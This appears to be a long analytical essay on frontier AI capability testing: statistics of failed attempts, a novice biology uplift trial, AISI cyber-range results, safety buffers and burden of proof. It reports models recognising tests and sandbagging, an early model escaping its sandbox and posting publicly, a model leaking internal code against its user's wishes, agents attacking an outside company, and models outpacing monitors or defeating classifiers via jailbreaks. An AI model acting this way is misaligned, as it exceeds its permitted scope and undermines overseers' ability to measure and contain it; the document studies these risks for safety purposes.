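| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
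| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Beyond the first few rows, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

Even a 1 percent success rate may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. To keep the overall chance below 5 percent, the success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.026 percent. Testers would need roughly 11,700 attempts without a success to show that the rate is that low.

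This matters most when the attacker can easily recognise success. A hacker can run each piece of attack code and see whether it works. A novice who receives 200 sets of laboratory instructions may have no way to tell which one is right, and trying each could take weeks.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that the testers' setup is as good as an attacker's. More repetitions don't fix weak elicitation, because 300 attempts with the same prompt and tools may all fail for the same reason, while a different prompt might succeed immediately.

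Common testing practice falls well short of these numbers. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times per model in each condition, and counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded. Discounting lucky successes this way is sensible when comparing generations of models. But if a model can complete a task one time in ten, the rule would miss it about 92 percent of the time. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability should count a task as within the model's reach after a single genuine success.

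### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory shows how hard it is to interpret a result of "no difference". In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off.

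Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. The researchers told them the goal of each task, but participants had to work out the method and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

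The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made people less successful, to 2.62 times.

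So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

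The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. It ended in August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only on day 28. Models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that newer systems with specialised biology training make less often. Users may also improve. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better interfaces and automated laboratory equipment. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

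A computer-based study from the same month had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so these novices were not getting the models' full ability either. The results most likely differ from the laboratory trial's because models help far more with knowledge and analysis than with the practical skill of handling cells and equipment. A developer that used only the computer tasks would probably overestimate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

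### Models that recognise a test

The tests so far assume that a model tries as hard in a test as it would for a real user. But models can often tell when they are being tested, and might behave differently. A model might deliberately underperform on a test of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It might also cheat by exploiting being in a test, and so appear more capable than it is.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models distinguish tests from real use. The models read records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary users, and judged which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

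These figures probably overstate how often models notice tests on their own, because Li and colleagues asked them directly. Another approach is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These counts may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

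It is much less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Li and colleagues describe measuring unprompted recognition, and whether models act on it, as an open problem.

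For a capability threshold, this uncertainty weakens low scores as evidence more than high ones, because a model can deliberately fail a problem it could solve. A working solution to a hard problem does show capability, provided testers check that the model did not cheat. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how easily models can recognise each test alongside its results, and that safety arguments account for the possibility that the model behaved differently because it was being tested.

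### When the tests become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Researchers created Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025 partly to replace it. When the new test was released, the best model scored 13.4 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7 percent.

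A test that developers use to rule out danger can stop being useful while models still get many of its questions wrong. METR's template suggests that developers publish an "early warning" score for each test, a score below which they are confident a model has not reached the threshold. Once models routinely exceed that score, the test can no longer show that they are below the threshold. In the template's reference scores for one set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, o1-preview came close to human experts, scoring 73.1 percent to their 79 percent. Its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 57.4 percent.

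Developers can build harder tests, but they have to keep doing so. METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 METR expanded the set of tasks behind this measure from 170 to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later it reported that most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and that it needed new ones as models advanced. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure".

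Evaluators can also investigate a model's effects rather than rely on tests of the model. METR did this for Anthropic's threshold on automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence that outsiders do not normally see, and even the people who saw all of it were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

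Readers can come to different conclusions about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. An investigation can continue after every benchmark has saturated, but few people can check its conclusions, whereas anyone can check a benchmark score.

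### Who runs the tests and what they can see

Developers run most tests themselves and bring in outside groups to check or add to the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for release. The testers included METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. McFadyen and colleagues report that Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

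Outside evaluators need more access than customers get to measure a model's full ability, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the dangerous ability. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without guardrails and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account. METR said that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on its own judgement calls.

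Testing a powerful model also carries risks. According to OpenAI, AISI stopped a set of cyber tests in July 2026 after a model used real accounts and services outside the test boundary.

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. In the example it gives, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

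OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators in September 2026. That month OpenAI also published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

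- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
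- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyses training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read their unedited reasoning along with selected tests and safety documents. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It may also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

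Transluce itself writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise.

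OpenAI designed the programme's first phase to study alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The assessors may learn whether a model misbehaves and whether OpenAI would catch it, but their main task is not to decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI still makes that decision about its own models, using whatever evidence its own testers and outside groups such as METR and AISI have collected before release.

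## Sudden capability jumps and the assumptions they break

A model may become more capable between tests, and the safety buffer between the alarm and the threshold has to cover that gain. A capability jump is a gain larger than the buffer allowed for. The developer then finds out only after the model has passed the threshold, when staff or customers may already be using it.

### Where jumps come from

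The most obvious cause of a sudden jump is a larger or better pretraining run, but for several years pretraining contributed surprisingly little to OpenAI's progress. Mowshowitz points out that the company's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's models still improved greatly during those three years, almost entirely through later training such as reinforcement learning.

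Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* around the time of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers also used more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer in the same few months, so the causes are hard to separate. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such restricted conditions. If that is right, a tester who withheld tools could have missed the jump.

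A model can also do more without any new training if its users let it work for longer. In cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, across 289 software and cyber tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none of them could do it.

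Researchers disagree about how much extra computation during use can improve a model's performance. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds diminishing returns, with performance eventually levelling off in every generation of models. It estimates that a developer who cuts training computation to a tenth needs about 25 times as much computation during use to compensate. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds no plateau in tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. The type of task may explain the difference. A long attack gives a persistent model many chances to recover from its mistakes, and MIRI also finds that larger models gain most from extra tokens on long, hard tasks.

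Running many copies at once has a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is about 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The chance could be higher if the copies share their findings, and would be lower if they all make the same mistake.

A model can become more capable without getting a new name. AISI later received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second network that the earlier snapshot had never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that later versions of one model can change estimates of what the best AI can do. A deployment gate applied only when a new model launches would miss such a gain.

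### Are the leaps real?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks on which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, a developer might see no sign of them in the previous model.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten steps and the model gets a point only if every step is right. A model with 50 percent accuracy on each step would score about 0.1 percent. At 80 percent accuracy it would score 11 percent, and at 95 percent, 60 percent. The score seems to jump, although accuracy on each step has improved steadily. If the model gets partial credit for each correct step, the leap disappears.

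Later evidence supports some of each position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pretraining loss instead of size, and finds that models with the same loss perform about equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. On some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a certain value. This happens even with smoother scoring, so the choice of score does not explain every jump.

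A jump caused by all-or-nothing scoring can still be a real danger, because many harms are all-or-nothing too. An attacker who completes half the steps of a break-in usually gains nothing. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. That is a moderate improvement in steps, but Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three out of ten attempts, while Opus 4.6 never did.

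Testers can therefore get earlier warning by recording partial progress, even when the threshold is set at complete success. They still may not know how much partial progress comes before the first success, and they can't infer it from the loss curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

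### A break in OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had measured on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2 percent a year to falling about 14 percent a year. The calculation leaves out a newer internal model.

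Measurement problems could explain part of the break. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the published figures may not be adjusted for that. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the whole break.

Another explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around the time of the break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then apply its accumulated improvements and spare computing power in quick succession. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI clearing a backlog, and the pace should slow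 once the backlog is gone.

Capability tests show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of 5 December in which METR suggests that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. That could make loss and capability indices move differently. METR offers this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

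An earlier argument of the same kind concerned the indices themselves. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

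For someone setting a safety buffer, a single burst of progress can be as dangerous as a lasting acceleration. If two years of delayed improvements arrived within a few months, they would exceed a buffer based on the slow years before them. Whether the faster pace is permanent matters more for the next buffer, which should stay large if it is. But none of this shows that dangerous abilities are growing seven times as fast as before, because loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the index scores suggest that useful ability rose much less abruptly.

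### AISI's network tests, April to December 2026

AISI's cyber tests measure something closer to a dangerous ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR's data on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated estimates, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for recent models, compared with METR's original estimate of 7 months.

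Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated what Mythos Preview can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet was released without causing a catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, because a released model has safeguards and its users may not try to cause one.

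The simulated networks show the change most clearly.

| Network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended, with a planted route | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview, April | none |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
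| Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April, AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because AISI's networks had no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI built Zero Energy partly to find out. The work took five months and involved the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve it, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

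After twelve successes in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent (0.05^(1/12)). GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the contrast may overstate the jump.

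Besides running without the models' cyber safeguards, the test was easier than a real attack because of how it was set up. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or stay inside a live network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The next version will test breaking in separately from moving around inside the network.

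The network was also smaller than most companies', with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. The models had no internet access, but both Astra models still formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. AISI therefore treats the result as a minimum estimate of their ability.

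### The assumptions that safeguards rest on

A model's safeguards depend on containment assumptions, which are beliefs about what the model cannot do or cannot get past. Five are especially common, and a sudden capability jump can undermine each of them.

| Assumption | What depends on it | How a jump can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Wide access with ordinary safeguards | The model completes a whole attack where it used to manage only parts |
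| The sandbox holds | Tests and internal use of models with few restrictions | The model finds a way out that its developers did not know about |
| The monitor has the advantage | Uses in which someone is supposed to catch misbehaviour | The model acts too quickly, or in ways the monitor does not recognise |
| The weights are secure | All the safeguards on a hosted model | A more capable attacker, or the model itself, gets through the company's defences |
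| Misuse is expensive | Acceptance of risks that few attackers could afford to cause | Attacks become cheap enough for many people to attempt |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that should prevent a model from affecting anything outside it. A monitor may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, often a smaller and cheaper one. If the monitored model improves but the monitor does not, the monitor may lose its advantage. There is less public evidence about this assumption than about lack of skill, because nobody was monitoring AISI's networks. However, the Astra models used original methods, which is a reason for concern because a monitor that looks for known techniques could miss new ones.

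The cost assumption weakened considerably between two versions of Astra. At the earlier version's median cost of $429, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 23 successful attacks on networks like Zero Energy. At the later version's $168, the same money would pay for about 59. Real attackers face other obstacles, including a model's safeguards and the risk of arrest. But a risk estimate that treats computing costs as a serious obstacle could be out of date within months.

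The assumptions also tend to fail together. Suppose a company relies on a sandbox, a monitor and secure storage for its model weights, and each has a 10 percent chance of failing against a given model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 1,000. A jump in hacking ability might raise each chance to 50 percent, and the chance that all three fail to one in eight. The failures may also be linked, because a model that escapes its sandbox may be able to interfere with the monitor. A company that counts its layers of protection without asking what ability would defeat them all could greatly overestimate its safety.

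### Tests that reached the outside world

Several of these assumptions failed in 2026, some of them while developers were still testing their models.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from a constrained environment and then posted about its success on public websites. In another case, a model posted internal code on a public page against its user's wishes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* takes both examples from Anthropic's account of the model, and notes that the early versions took such actions in pursuit of goals their users had given them. After the escape, Anthropic could no longer assume that the sandbox would hold, and the user whose code was posted had been wrong to rely on the model to keep internal material private.

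OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, says that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Astra was the first model that OpenAI could not rule out as Critical, so the attack came from models that had not raised that concern. OpenAI therefore could not safely assume that a model below its highest threshold would not attack outside systems.

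A separate breach on 19 July affected OpenAI's own research infrastructure during an evaluation called ExploitGym (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*). Developers keep model weights on their own infrastructure, so the breach is a reason to worry about weight security. Independent testing did not remove the problem, since AISI had to stop its own cyber tests the same month.

Not every one of these incidents proves a sudden jump. A badly configured sandbox can fail against a weak model, and AISI's setup error in the Zero Energy test shows that experienced testers make mistakes. Such mistakes are more dangerous with a more capable model, which can exploit an opening that a weaker one would miss. A developer therefore needs strong containment before it runs a test that might reveal a dangerous ability, because the test itself may cause harm if the developer waits for the result before tightening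 security.

### How large the safety buffer should be

The required buffer can be calculated if the developer is willing to estimate how fast the ability is growing. Suppose that the threshold is the ability to complete cyber tasks that take an expert 64 hours, and that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months. The developer tests every three months. The buffer has to cover three things:

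- **Growth between tests:** three months is three-quarters of a doubling.
- **Weak elicitation:** the developer allows one doubling in case an attacker gets more out of the model than its testers did.
- **Measurement error:** the developer allows half a doubling for the limited number of tasks and attempts.

The total is 2.25 doublings. The alarm should go off at 64 ÷ 2^2.25, or about 13.5 hours. In general, for *t* months between tests and a doubling time of *d* months:

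alarm = threshold ÷ 2^(*t*/*d* + elicitation allowance + error allowance)

With the same threshold, tests and allowances, the alarm depends heavily on the speed of progress.

| Doubling time | Growth between tests | Total buffer | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0.375 doublings | 1.875 doublings | 17.4 hours |
| 4 months | 0.75 doublings | 2.25 doublings | 13.5 hours |
| 2 months | 1.5 doublings | 3 doublings | 8 hours |
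| 1 month | 3 doublings | 4.5 doublings | 2.8 hours |

If the developer misestimates the doubling time, its model can far exceed the threshold before the next test. Suppose the developer sets its alarm at 13.5 hours and its model scores 13. If both allowances are fully needed, the model's true ability is about 37 hours. The developer expects this to grow to about 62 hours by the next test, just inside the threshold. If ability actually doubles every month, it will reach about 294 hours by then.

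One doubling may also be too small an allowance for elicitation. Figures reported by The Decoder imply that a task twice as long needs roughly three to four times as many tokens. A tester who gives the model a tenth of the tokens an attacker would buy could therefore underestimate the length of task it can complete by nearly two doublings. With a doubling time of four months, allowing for a second doubling would lower the alarm threshold from 13.5 hours to 6.7.

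An alarm is useful only if tests can measure ability at the level where it is set. The alarm in the example is set at 13.5 hours, but the longest of AISI's separate cyber tasks takes 12. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The time horizon also depends on the required success rate. AISI uses 80 percent and METR's best-known measure uses 50 percent, so a threshold of "64-hour tasks" is incomplete until the developer says how often the model must succeed.

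With the alarm set at 2.8 hours, the developer would start treating models as dangerous when their measured ability was less than a twentieth of the threshold. Many of those models would be harmless, and their users would lose access or face extra restrictions for no benefit. Testing more often can reduce this problem by allowing a higher alarm. If ability doubles every month but the developer tests weekly, ability grows by about a quarter of a doubling between tests, and the alarm can rise to about 19 hours.

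Developers can run automated tests weekly, but in a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, the experiment alone takes eight weeks. If the ability doubles monthly, it will grow about fourfold before such a trial ends. The developer then has to rely on quick tests, whose high scores are hard to interpret, or restrict the model until the trial is finished.

### When to test again

Developers can retest a model after a set time, after a measured gain, or when people start using it differently. Anthropic's policy used to combine the first two, calling for a full new assessment after a fourfold gain in effective computing power or after six months of further tuning and other improvements. The current policy uses the looser phrase "significantly more capable".

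The old rule was easy to check but could allow a large gain between tests. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months (12 × log 4 ÷ log 9), so the six-month limit would come first. If task length doubles every four months, the 1.5 doublings in six months would use up two-thirds of the 2.25-doubling buffer in the example. If it doubles every month, a model could go from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks before the next test was due.

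The current wording can cover a gain from any source, including a new tool or a newer checkpoint, without anyone having to convert it into computing power. But someone must decide what counts as significant, and outsiders cannot easily tell when a test is overdue. A developer may also need to test a model to find out whether it has improved enough to need testing.

A cheap automated test can solve most of that problem if the developer runs it often and decides in advance how large a gain will require a full evaluation. A maximum interval between full evaluations is still useful in case the cheap test misses something. The developer should also test again before giving the model new tools, a much larger token budget or access to more sensitive systems, because these changes can make it more capable without new training.

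The tests need to begin well before release. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra after a few days of new internal results, while the model was still in development. A rule requiring tests only before a public launch would not have prompted the change.

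## Denial by default: who must prove what

Tests often leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a deployment gate needs a rule for that case. Under denial by default, the developer withholds the model unless it is shown to be safe. The opposite rule is to release the model unless someone shows that it has the dangerous ability.

### One ambiguous result under both rules

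In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success, the rules would lead to different decisions on this result.

The same data can justify different decisions, depending on the default. Under "release unless shown dangerous", someone would have to show that the model at least doubles success. The best estimate is well below 2 and the range includes no effect, so the developer releases the model. Under "withhold unless shown safe", the developer would have to show that the effect is smaller than a doubling. It can't, because the range extends to 2.62, so it withholds the model or adds safeguards.

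The choice of rule also affects how carefully developers test. Small trials give wide ranges, which help a developer if its critics must prove danger but hurt it if it must prove safety. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, the trial would need about 470 participants instead of 153 to bring the top of the range below 2. Denial by default gives the developer a reason to pay for the larger trial, but the developer still gains from weak elicitation, which lowers the estimate itself.

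The burden of proof determines who must make the case, and the standard of proof determines how strong it must be. A company that takes on the burden of showing safety changes little if it may accept a weak argument from its own staff.

### The "cannot rule out" standard in May 2025

Anthropic explicitly took on the burden of proof in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough below its thresholds. If it could not make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", in the words of version 2.2 of its policy. To make the case, Anthropic had only to find that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available ways of improving finished models.

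The rule first made a difference with Claude Opus 4. The threshold was an earlier version of the one for known weapons, and covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. A model past it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the threshold for the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, including virus acquisition. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside red-teamers found Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3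 safeguards and released the model with them.

The precaution was relatively easy to take because Anthropic had prepared for it. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to build the stronger safeguards for its next top model whether or not that model needed them. Without that work, the same doubt could have delayed the release. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also says the company may remove the safeguards if further testing shows that Opus 4 is below the threshold. Users would face the restrictions until Anthropic finished its tests, which take longer as models approach a threshold.

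If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's policy committed the company only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. A critic on the forum LessWrong wrote in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that this could permit more or less indefinite deployment without those safeguards. The objection is fair because the clause set no deadline.

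Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and said it had ruled this out. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that the company had never publicly defined ASL-4, although its 2023 policy had promised a definition by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Version 2.2 of the policy did describe an ability that would probably require ASL-4, substantially boosting the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, so testers knew what to test for. But Anthropic had not published the safeguards ASL-4 would require, so outsiders could not tell what the company would have done if it had been unable to rule out ASL-4.

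### What a safety case has to show

A developer discharges the burden with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main argument may be one of inability, control or trustworthiness. Once Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the ability, it needed a control argument, based on its safeguards. The argument it published runs roughly as follows:

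1. Making such a weapon is slow and error-prone, so an attacker would need the model's help many times over a long period.
2. The attacker would therefore need a "universal jailbreak", a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards on many different questions.
3. Separate AI models, called classifiers, read what goes into and comes out of Opus 4 and block dangerous material. They make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, and some of the jailbreaks that do work make the model's answers too poor to be useful.
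4. Anthropic looks for the remaining jailbreaks by reviewing past conversations, paying people who report them and watching online forums and black markets.
5. It can retrain the classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks.

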